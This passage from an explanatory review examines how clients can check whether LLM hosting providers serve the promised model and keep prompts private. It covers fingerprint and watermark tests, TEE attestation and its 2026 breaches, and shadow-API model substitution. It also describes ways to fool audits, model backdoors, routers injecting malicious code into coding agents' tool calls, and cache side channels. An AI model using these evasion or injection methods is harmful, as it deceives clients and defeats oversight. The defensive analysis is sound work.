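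A provider could still send the client a cheaper model's answer and run the advertised model alongside to produce the record. In Liu's tests this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would save almost nothing. That is a good deterrent against a provider that wants to save money, but it does much less to stop one that wants to change a particular answer, such as a command to a coding agent, and is willing to pay for the extra computation.

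*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that many services show beside the answer. A trusted auditor works with the provider in advance. For each model, the auditor secretly chooses about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the secret word list to test which model wrote it.

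At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions among four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, depending on the subject. Detection fell to 79% when the researchers translated the summaries into another language and back. In the worst case, the test accepted 62.9% of summaries forged by a model trained on genuine ones. The test also checks only the summary, so a provider that produces summaries and answers separately can attach a genuine summary to a cheaper model's answer.

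### When the provider trains for the audit

Fingerprint tests identify a model by its characteristic behavior, which a provider can change by retraining the model. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, found that a fine-tuned weak model often passed these tests as a stronger model from the same family. Results were mixed when the two models came from different families, and the experiments used only small models.

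This undermines part of the deterrence calculation, which treats p as a fixed property of the test. A provider that retrains a model once can lower p for every client that uses the same test, and spread the expense over all of them. The detection rates for API-TAIL came from ordinary substitutes that nobody had trained to pass it, so they may overstate how often the test would catch a provider that had prepared for it. An analyst who assumes that providers respond to incentives has to expect them to evade the audit when that is profitable. The analyst can rule out unprofitable motives, but has to consider the provider's best strategy against the audit, much as cryptographers do.

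To pass an audit, a provider needs to imitate a model only on the kinds of question that auditors ask. Bruckner argues that imitating it on any everyday question would more or less require running the model, which would leave the provider nothing to gain. Auditors can change their questions and keep the new ones secret. Bruckner suggests rewording the prompts for each audit, but leaves it to future work to test whether fingerprints survive this. Secrecy also makes it harder for a provider to contest a result and for anyone else to confirm it.

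Recomputation avoids this contest, because a weaker model can't reproduce the promised model's exact numbers. Suppose the client sends a random 1% of its requests to a second provider, with the same settings and random numbers, and uses a referee to settle any disagreement. A provider that diverts 50,000 requests a month to a weaker model would have about 500 of them rechecked, so it would be very unlikely to escape detection. The client would pay for little extra computation beyond what it takes to make the results reproducible. But the second provider needs the model's weights. If only the model's maker has them, the client has to rely on tests of the text or on whatever evidence the maker agrees to supply.

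## The case for relying on contracts and attested hardware

A model's maker can run the model on hardware that reports which program is running, which gives customers evidence of how their requests are handled without releasing the weights. This evidence can also cover secrecy, which customers can't check by testing a provider's answers, because a provider that secretly keeps a prompt returns the same answer as one that deletes it. People who favour contracts and attested hardware accept that a provider might want to misbehave, and they rely on legal penalties to discourage it and on the hardware to make it hard to hide.

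### What a contract adds

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Fireworks AI and MiniMax among the companies that offer it. A provider that keeps this promise has no old prompts for a thief or a court to take, but it can still read each prompt while the model processes it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines ZDR as not "routinely" storing prompts and responses, which allows exceptions.

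A contract can also give the client the right to audit the provider, or require reports from an independent auditor who can question staff and inspect settings. It can also make the provider liable for damage. Suppose Snoogle leaks the bank's loan files, costing the bank $3 million. If the contract makes Snoogle fully liable, the bank can recover the money. If it caps liability at one year's fees of $200,000, the bank bears the other $2.8 million. Either way, the bank gets some compensation, which a mathematical check on Snoogle's work would not provide.

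Legal protection is most useful against a large company with assets and a known address. Flashbots, a research organisation that works with trusted hardware, points out that a company renting machines from Google signs a contract, trusts Google's operational security and has legal recourse if something goes wrong. Clients of a shadow API don't have that recourse when its operator is anonymous, because they don't know whom to sue.

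A client can rarely tell when a provider has broken a promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Kang describes two cases from 2026. The software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI had retained data despite a contractual commitment to ZDR. MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and later opened them. Some of the links came from requests that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, had identified as ZDR. A ZDR promise has to cover every system that handles a prompt, including those built for other purposes, so a company could break it without any manager deciding to.

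A broken promise can have consequences once someone discovers it. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, but only after the security company Dragos reported leaks at several providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of the withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter now requires assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility.

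### A private request, step by step

Private inference can rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead of computing on encrypted data. Anthropic's design paper lists three properties of a TEE. Even the machine's operating system can't read the TEE's memory. Its debugging features are off, so the operator can't watch or alter the program as it runs. The TEE can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that it is running the expected code.

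Suppose the bank wants to send an applicant's file to a model that Snoogle runs in a TEE. Snoogle first publishes the source code of the program that will handle the file, along with the program's measurement, a hash that changes if even one byte of the program changes. When the protected machine starts, the hardware calculates the measurement of the program it has loaded.

That program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it. The bank then sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns an attestation. In simplified form, this is

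Sign(m, H(pk), n)

where m is the measurement, pk is the public key, H is a hash function and n is the bank's random number. The chip signs with a secret key that the bank can trace back to the chip maker.

The bank checks the signature, compares m with the published measurement, and confirms that the attestation covers pk. The random number shows that Snoogle has not replayed an old attestation. If a graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, the bank needs evidence about that chip too.

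The bank now encrypts the applicant's file with pk. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the encrypted request may pass through a reseller on its way to the protected machine. There, a proxy program decrypts it and hands it to the software that runs the model. The answer goes back encrypted with a key the bank supplied.

Public logs record attestations and code changes, so auditors can later check what ran on a given day. Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service in such a log, and users' devices connect only to machines whose measurements match an entry. Apple also provides a virtual test environment where outsiders can examine the software. If a manager or a court ordered Apple to copy one person's requests, and this required new code, Apple would have to publish the altered build or the person's device would refuse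 to connect. Outsiders might overlook the published change, but it would stay in the log permanently.

A real service may involve several protected machines. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, traced a request through Venice, a company that resells access to models. His software encrypts the prompt on the user's own computer, so Venice's network carries only ciphertext. A gateway run by another company, Phala, decrypts the prompt inside a TEE and checks the next machine's attestation before forwarding the prompt towards the GPU. The user therefore relies on the gateway's code to check the rest of the route.

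Attestation can protect the correctness of results as well as secrecy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). If the client's software enforces such a policy, the provider can't secretly switch to a cheaper model. The provider can still keep the model's weights private, since a hash is enough to identify them.

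The protection also takes little extra computation. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the performance overhead on GPUs as modest, and notes that existing programs can run in a GPU's TEE without changes. NVIDIA offers the feature on its H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 processors. By contrast, the Puma system, which computes on secret shares, took minutes per token. The most practical argument for attested hardware is that a client can use it today with large models and get answers at close to normal speed. Miller reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published white papers on private inference before OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it.

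### Whom the client trusts instead

Attested hardware reduces the client's reliance on the provider, but the client then has to rely on other people:

| What could go wrong | Whom the client relies on with only a contract | Whom the client relies on with attested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's staff read prompts in memory | The provider | The chip maker |
| The provider runs a different program | The provider | The chip maker, and whoever checks the attestation |
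| The program stores or leaks prompts | The provider | The people who wrote and reviewed the program |
| Someone tampers physically with the machine | Whoever owns the machine | Still largely whoever owns the machine |
| The model contains a backdoor | The model's maker | The model's maker |

Like a checksum, attestation doesn't help against a backdoor that the maker planted before release.

According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the client must trust the chip maker to protect the root keys behind its attestations, write sound firmware (the chip's built-in software) and prevent side channels, which are clues such as timing that reveal what a program is doing. The paper adds that the method depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips designed by Google and Amazon. If the provider signed its own receipt instead, the client would not need to trust a chip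 maker, but it would have to trust the provider it wants to check.

Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken these protections. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack defeated the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker had to control the operating system and attach a small device to the memory, using equipment that hobbyists could assemble for less than $1,000. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations, and could then run GPU work outside the TEE while passing NVIDIA's checks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that the need for physical access does not excuse these failures, because secure hardware is supposed to withstand it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another attack that requires controlling the server and attaching a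 device to its memory.

A malicious provider that owns its machines can therefore defeat the hardware by tampering with them. Contracts can help prevent this. Suppose Snoogle, which might profit from reading the bank's files, rents protected machines from a large cloud company. Only the cloud company then has physical access to the machines, and it has little to gain from loan applications and a great deal to lose in court. A physical attack would probably require the two companies to cooperate. Flashbots argues that in this setting the danger from physical access "barely matters". If the bank can confirm where the machine is, the contract and the hardware together protect it much better than either would alone.

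Clients also need someone to examine the code, since few can do it themselves. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. In one, the system loaded some of its settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the measurement.

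Auditing is harder when a provider wants to keep its code secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the audit tools in a TEE. The hardware would certify that source code with a given hash received a given verdict under published test settings, without revealing the code. A client would still need to judge whether the tests were good enough.

### What failed in 2026

Phala offers only TEE-based inference, but an attacker still read its clients' requests. Miller writes that the breached server ran in a developer bypass mode, and that the attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. The main failure was therefore a misconfiguration. Kang notes that the hardware worked as designed, and Miller believes a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

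Phala had some warning. An open-source developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported production traffic passing through software left in a development bypass mode. In June, Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) had disclosed a separate flaw in its management software that let an attacker modify some customers' protected machines and possibly read secrets stored in their settings. Miller lists Phala among the three providers that OpenRouter apparently removed. In the month before 11 November, OpenRouter had sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic. After that it sent none, a loss that would hurt a company more than most fines.

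Software failed at NEAR AI, another private-inference provider. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models inside the TEE. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those sent in confidential mode. Miller adds that NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and that a bug in the company's own proxy let an outsider reach them. The attestation could correctly identify the program without protecting clients, because the approved program itself had the flaw.

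Venice's encryption has a flaw in its software design. A security researcher known as KTibow reported in November that the key used to encrypt the model's answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, through Venice's server. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on that server, could substitute another key and read the answers. This undermines Venice's zero data retention (ZDR) claims, because a client who checks the protected machine still depends on a server outside it. Separately, Bednar had found that the gateway ran a development version of its base software and assembled part of its code at startup, instead of running a fixed program whose exact code the hardware had measured.

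Another weakness is in how clients connect to protected machines. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can relay a genuine machine's attestation, so that the client verifies the genuine machine but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

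The flaw is in the protocol, which checks what software is running but not where. It affects Meta's system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. It also weakens the argument for renting machines from a trustworthy cloud company, since a client may not be able to tell whether it has reached one of that company's machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Google Cloud's attestations carried no real endorsement from Google for two common kinds of TEE. A newer method, Proof of Cloud, uses witnesses to establish which company operates a machine, even without that company's support.

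*Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, an audit by Kang and his colleagues, examined six TEE-based systems for AI inference and identified nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification could succeed even though the model was the wrong one or nobody had checked the settings used to generate the answer. In others, nothing showed that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same computation. These failures are in the software that collects and checks the evidence. Because of them, a provider could sometimes substitute a model and still pass verification, which removes one of the main advantages of attested hardware over tests of the answers.

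### How defenders of the approach respond

Defenders of attested hardware can point out that the hardware itself did not fail in the Phala and NEAR AI incidents. The attackers got in through a bypass mode, a missing password and ordinary bugs, all of which engineers know how to fix. The physical attacks show that the hardware can fail, but they require physical access to the machine. A remote intruder will usually find it easier to look for a software bug.

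The defence is less convincing for clients choosing a service, because a provider has to get the software and configuration right too. Miller calculates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, yet one of them, Phala, was among the three providers OpenRouter apparently removed. Offering only protected inference didn't make Phala safe, though a single case can't show that such providers are less secure than others.

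Public code is a better argument for the approach. KTibow and Bednar found the faults without privileged access, and a client of an ordinary provider can't have anyone inspect the software this way. NEAR AI has kept its code and settings public since the attack. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had been reviewing every version of the software since July. In August it noticed that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them from outside access.

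But teemoon missed the two bugs that the attacker combined with these weaknesses in November. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw in Venice's encryption. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review of dstack, the framework that NEAR AI and Phala both build on. He knows of no private-inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting faults in it. Publishing code lets people look for faults, but finding them takes time and skill. A client with a large contract could pay for a professional audit or require the provider to pay for one.

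Formal verification could make the client less dependent on reviewers. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property in every execution the proof covers, whereas a reviewer can examine only some of those executions. Kang and his colleagues have built two early systems, including Verity, which runs a language model with 600 million weights. Its proofs show that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns only through the requesting client's encrypted channel. For example, if one user sends a medical record, nothing left in memory can affect the next user's answer.

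The other system, Bastion, takes an existing program called llama2.c, which runs Llama models, and proves that the compiled version can't create, change or delete files. It can send output only through one private channel. This holds for any set of 7 billion weights in the supported format, so retraining the model doesn't require a new proof.

Both proofs cover simpler systems than SGLang, which has to serve many users and many kinds of model at high speed. Proofs for software as large as SGLang would address the most serious gap that the NEAR AI incident exposed. Clients would still rely on the provider to run the verified program with the hardware's protections switched on, and on their own software to refuse the connection otherwise.

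## The case for defending against outsiders first

Most defenses against a provider take money or staff time that the client could spend on other threats. Snoogle might cheat the bank one day, but outsiders already try to break into banks' systems and defraud them. Many security professionals would deal with the outsiders first, and some think a malicious provider is the wrong place to start.

### Attackers who take the easy way

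Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the assumptions behind more than fifty papers on defences against adversarial examples. In nearly all of them, the attacker starts from a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found none. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. They argue that researchers who claim to be improving security should name at least one real system whose attackers fit their assumptions.

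The paper is about attacks on finished models through their inputs, by people such as spammers, video pirates and phone thieves. It mentions corrupted training data only as a separate problem, so it is not an argument against assuming a malicious provider. But its test can be applied to providers. The routers that inserted malicious code into coding agents' tool calls easily meet it, because researchers caught them doing it. Snoogle's undetectable backdoor meets it less well, because it began as a thought experiment, and in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues were still discussing what such backdoors would mean "if proven practical".

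A dishonest provider also has simpler attacks than planting a backdoor. Snoogle could sell the loan files or, if it hosts the classifier, change one applicant's result. A bank has probably guarded against the wrong attack if it spends its whole security budget on ruling out cryptographic backdoors but still sends Snoogle readable loan files.

This is a good argument about which of a provider's attacks to stop first, but it doesn't show that we should defend against outsiders before providers. It also depends on who runs the classifier. Once the bank runs it on its own machines, Snoogle can no longer alter the answers, and a backdoor may be the easiest way left to influence who gets a loan.

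### Spending where the attacks are

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks on models. Computing gradients here means calculating how each small change to an input would alter the model's output.

In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues describe searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none caused by adversarial examples. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks. The researchers conclude that attackers choose the cheapest strategy that works, and that defenders should put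 the most likely threats first. They also found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, and only three gave any cost in dollars.

The slides' examples all involve outsiders, and none of the slides discuss malicious providers. The researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The budget argument also applies to providers. Suppose the bank has $100,000 to spend. Better protection against outsiders would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 30% to 10%, which is worth $200,000 a year on average. Protection against Snoogle would remove a one in 10,000 chance of a $50 million loss, which is worth $5,000. The bank should spend the money on protection against outsiders, unless it has badly underestimated the risk from Snoogle. The two options would be equally good if that risk were one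 in 250.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, makes a similar point about defences that reduce a model's ordinary accuracy. Let q be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by c and lowers it on attacked inputs by b, it reduces total errors only when

q × b > (1 − q) × c.

The break-even value of q was 7.1% for one defended image classifier that Gilmer and colleagues discuss. Goodfellow thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

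The weak point in the budget argument is that the client estimates risk from incident records, which contain only what somebody noticed. Suppose clients notice half of the attacks by outsiders but only one in 100 cases of cheating by a provider. If a record lists 50 outsider attacks and one case of cheating, there were probably about 100 of each. These detection rates are invented, but a provider that keeps the logs can hide more than an outsider can.

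A low count can also mean that defences are working. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, ranks the risks to applications built on language models. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list's compilers checked a vote of practitioners against 7,714 real incidents, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if only the incidents had counted. It stayed first, partly because the compilers attributed its low count to years of work on stopping it. That explanation fits providers poorly, since few clients have any defence against them, and the greater worry is that attacks by providers went unnoticed.

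Past incidents are also a poor guide when the cost of attacking changes. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. When language models reduce that cost, targets that were not worth attacking become profitable. This is a reason to revise budgets often, but it applies at least as much to outsiders as to providers.

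Researchers may also have overestimated what outsiders can do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 practitioners, which found that all six of the most studied threat models applied to some real uses of AI, but that research often gave attackers access they seldom have in practice. This criticism applies much less to a provider, because a company that trains a model needs the training data and weights to do its job.

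### Where official guidance puts the provider

The NIST taxonomy does not rank attackers, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organisations should weigh the risks. The taxonomy notes that an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor, particularly when a client outsources training, and that attackers can offer maliciously designed models for others to build on. If undetectable backdoors prove practical, Vassilev and colleagues expect preventing insider threats throughout the supply chain to become more important. Such prevention would help against a rogue employee, but much less against a company whose managers ordered the backdoor.

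They also recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm a model's output can do, citing the machine-learning principles of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The advice works the same way whether the model's maker or an outsider corrupted the model, so a client can follow it without deciding which to fear more.

OWASP ranks risks rather than attackers. In its 2026 list, supply-chain risks fell from third to fourth and data and model poisoning from fourth to fifth, while excessive agency, giving a model more power to act than is safe, rose to third. The supply-chain category would cover both dishonest suppliers and honest ones whose files a stranger has corrupted, so its fall in rank is little evidence of how OWASP's voters see dishonest providers.

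| Guidance | Where a dishonest provider fits | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy, 2025 | Outsourced training; maliciously designed models | Does not rank attackers |
| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | Supply chain (4th); data and model poisoning (5th) | Does not separate dishonest suppliers from compromised ones |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques | Supply-chain compromise | Covers malicious files, but not secretly serving a different model |
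| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoned pretrained components | Applies only to high-risk systems |

*From Models to Services* compared seven groups of standards and laws, including OWASP's 2025 list. None required that customers be able to verify which model had handled a request or how many tokens they should pay for, which leaves customers to rely on the provider's word for both.

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* advised clients to use only trusted suppliers, and to vet and regularly audit them. It also warned that a model operator with unclear terms might train on a client's sensitive data. The guidance comes close to saying that clients shouldn't use a provider they distrust.

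### Why not choose a provider you trust?

If the bank thinks Snoogle might be malicious, hiring it seems strange. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a useful threat model should give both attacker and defender a chance of winning, with no practical attack that always succeeds. But a host that receives readable prompts can always copy them. If the bank assumes such a host is malicious, there is nothing to analyse, and the bank should take its data elsewhere.

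But many clients have no better alternative. *From Models to Services* points out that few organisations have the processors, data and engineers to train and run large models themselves. A bank that needs one particular model may have to buy access from its maker, and if it switched to another provider, it couldn't check that provider's honesty either.

Trust also varies with the task, so the bank might let Snoogle draft advertisements but not decide on loans. The bank can also change what it sends to Snoogle. *From Models to Services* examined 20 defences against providers and found six that a client could use without the provider's help. Five alter or hold back sensitive parts of the prompt. In one, the client's software changes words before sending the prompt, and a small model on the client's machine then repairs the answer. These five methods hide names better than the subject of the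 request, and stronger protection makes the answers less useful. The sixth tests whether the provider has substituted a different model, and does not keep the prompt secret.

A check on the provider's work is most valuable to a client who has no basis for trusting the provider. With a sound check, the bank could hire a cheap, unknown firm to multiply matrices. Telling clients to use only providers they trust would deny them that saving and make it harder for new firms to compete.

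### What large providers do for their clients

A big provider can afford security staff who watch for attacks around the clock, and it sees attacks on thousands of clients. Only the provider can install many defences. Of the 50 that *From Models to Services* examined, 30 require changes to the model or to the system that runs it. For example, a provider can train a model to give its operator's instructions priority over text in a web page, which makes prompt injection harder. A client that leaves a large provider because it fears the provider is dishonest may therefore become easier for outsiders to attack.

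The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report (2026)*, from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, cautions that hosting a model privately does not guarantee security either. An intruder inside the client's network could tamper with the training data or the weights, just as one inside a provider's network could.

Sharing a provider exposes clients to one another. Many services keep the results of processing the opening of a recent prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second prompt gets a faster answer. If clients share this cache, one of them can guess the start of another's prompt, submit the guess and see whether the answer comes back unusually quickly. *From Models to Services* describes an audit of 17 commercial services in late 2024, which detected caching at eight and sharing between users at seven of those.

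A small firm worried mainly about outsiders is probably still safer with a well-run large provider. But the security staff who protect the firm from outsiders work for the provider, so the firm can't rely on them for protection from the provider itself. The argument also doesn't apply to a reseller run by one anonymous person.

### Where distrust ends

A client that checks its provider's work does so with a program. Someone else usually wrote the compiler that turned the program into machine code, and another company made the chip that runs it. If the client distrusts its provider, it seems arbitrary to trust the compiler writer and the chipmaker.

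*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, shows how serious this problem is. It describes altering a compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and, when compiling it, add code that accepted a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have noticed the alteration, so Thompson added a second one. When the altered compiler compiled a clean copy of its own source, it put both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source, and the backdoor would survive every later compilation.

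Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that an attacker could use other low-level software, or even the instructions inside a chip, in the same way. He also suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of such tricks. That suggestion supports choosing a reputable provider over an elaborate check.

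Taken to its conclusion, though, the argument also undermines defences against outsiders, because firewalls and encryption software depend on compilers and chips too. In practice, clients trust something, and they can choose to trust something small. Freivalds' check takes a few lines of code, which the bank could write itself and run on two computers with different chips and compilers. A forged matrix would get through only if both computers failed or someone had corrupted both. The bank would still rely on other companies, but no longer on Snoogle's entire data centre.

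Engineers can also test a compiler for Thompson's trick. An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a test that David Wheeler developed in his PhD dissertation. A bank with a suspect compiler and its source code would compile that source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and always turns the same source into the same machine code, the second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden alteration would cause a mismatch unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching one.

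Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, drew a different lesson from the lecture, arguing that important systems should be treated as untrustworthy and guarded by independent limits on what they can do. For instance, a rule that a person must approve every loan above $50,000 limits the damage from a corrupt compiler, a dishonest provider or an outsider's trick, even if the bank didn't anticipate it.

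### Theorems and budgets

Much of this dispute comes from confusing which providers a theorem should cover with which defenses a client should pay for. A cryptographer can cover every provider without predicting what any of them will do, but a client needs at least rough predictions because money spent on one threat is not available for another.

Gilmer and colleagues demand realistic attackers only from papers that claim to improve security, and they accept that researchers may study small changes to images for other reasons. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may later be useful for security. A theorem about malicious providers can be valuable in the same way, even if no client should buy protection against them yet.

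The more a defense adds to the computing bill, the greater the danger must be to justify it. Freivalds' check takes so little computation that a bank outsourcing matrix products may as well use it. But if a proof of correct computation multiplies the bill by thousands, the bank needs a good reason to think the danger is large before requiring one.

The priority also depends on how much contact a system has with strangers. A chatbot on the bank's public website receives messages from anyone, so most of its security budget should probably go toward defending against outsiders. A classifier that runs on an isolated machine and sees only applications typed in by staff gives strangers far fewer ways to attack, so the firm that trained the model may be the most important attacker left to consider.

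## What is known about how providers behave

A client deciding how much to spend on protection against its provider needs some idea of how likely the provider is to misbehave. The public evidence has grown quickly since 2024, but it covers several kinds of event. Some providers cheat deliberately, for example by selling one model under another's name. Others break a promise through carelessness or poor design. Intruders steal what a provider holds. Honest providers also update their services, so clients end up using something different from what they tested. These events can look alike to a client, who may notice only that the answers have changed or that a secret has leaked.

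### An early test of hosted models

Gao, Liang and Guestrin made an early attempt to measure whether clients get the model they pay for in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their method treats a model's answers to a prompt as random draws from a probability distribution, and compares the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. It estimates

E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are answers from the provider, z and z′ are answers from the trusted copy, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. Real samples vary, so the test raises an alarm only if the total is larger than chance would usually produce.

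In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those from the weights Meta released. Secretly compressing the model to save money could cause this difference, but so could a software bug. The result therefore does not show how many providers cheated.

### The audit of shadow APIs

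Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues studied shadow APIs, the unofficial resellers of frontier models. They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for those APIs' web addresses, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Four of the services have since shut down.

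The researchers then audited three popular services, testing eight models on each. They sent these 24 endpoints questions designed to identify the underlying model and looked for the closest match among known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

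False alarms probably don't explain so many failures. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. That rate would mean less than one false alarm in 24. But the trial had only three honest endpoints, all run by the researchers, and a real reseller's settings might cause more errors.

Some of the mismatches are also hard to explain as attempts to save money:

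| What the answers resembled | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model, or one that does not reason step by step | 6 | GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B |
| An older version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat matched its release of March 2025 |
| A newer or larger model | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |

A reseller has little reason to give GPT-5 to a client who paid for GPT-5-mini. It seems more likely that the request was misdirected or the model was misidentified. In another of these four cases, the service seemed to supply the newer Gemini-2.5-flash instead of Gemini-2.0-flash, but it charged about seven times the older model's official price, so it may still have made a profit.

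Even the most suspicious matches are inconclusive. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, one of them at the official price, but their answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights. But their accuracy on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues would expect a much larger gap from such a small model, so a stronger one may have produced the answers. Model Equality Testing also showed that both services' answers differed from the official ones. Their clients were probably not getting the service they had paid for, but the audit can't establish what they got instead.

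The largest fall in accuracy occurred at endpoints that passed the identity check. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, so a researcher who tested it through one of them would have published less than half the true figure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers supplied the genuine model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. All three resellers' answers agreed with the official ones at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. That might point to a shared supplier or setting rather than three separate decisions to cheat, but the audit could not establish the cause.

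Model Equality Testing can also miss large drops in accuracy. One reseller's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 percentage points below the official version on the mathematics competition, yet the test detected no significant difference between their answers. A reseller's price did not predict how much accuracy fell, so clients couldn't protect themselves by paying more.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model but its answers match another. They stress that a mismatch does not prove intent. A shadow API's route to the model is hidden, so the reseller may have bought access from someone else who switched the model. The researchers also don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't audit. The audit is good evidence that buying from an unofficial reseller is risky, but it provides little evidence about companies that run their own models under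 their own names.

### Innocent changes behind the same name

Those companies can also change what a client receives without intending to cheat. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats a model's name as a reference to a configuration, which includes the weights, standing instructions, safety filters, software and hardware. The name is stable over a range of circumstances, such as different dates and countries, if it refers to the same configuration in all of them.

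OpenAI's older interface returned a code with each answer, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 of these codes for each of six OpenAI model names, using the same account, prompt and settings throughout. They found between 37 and 223 different codes per name. The most stable name was a dated version of GPT-4o, which clients would expect to stay fixed, but even its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of answers.

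A different code doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and moving a model to another server might change the code without affecting the answers. The study shows that clients can't use these codes to confirm they are still using the system they tested, but it doesn't measure how much the system changed.

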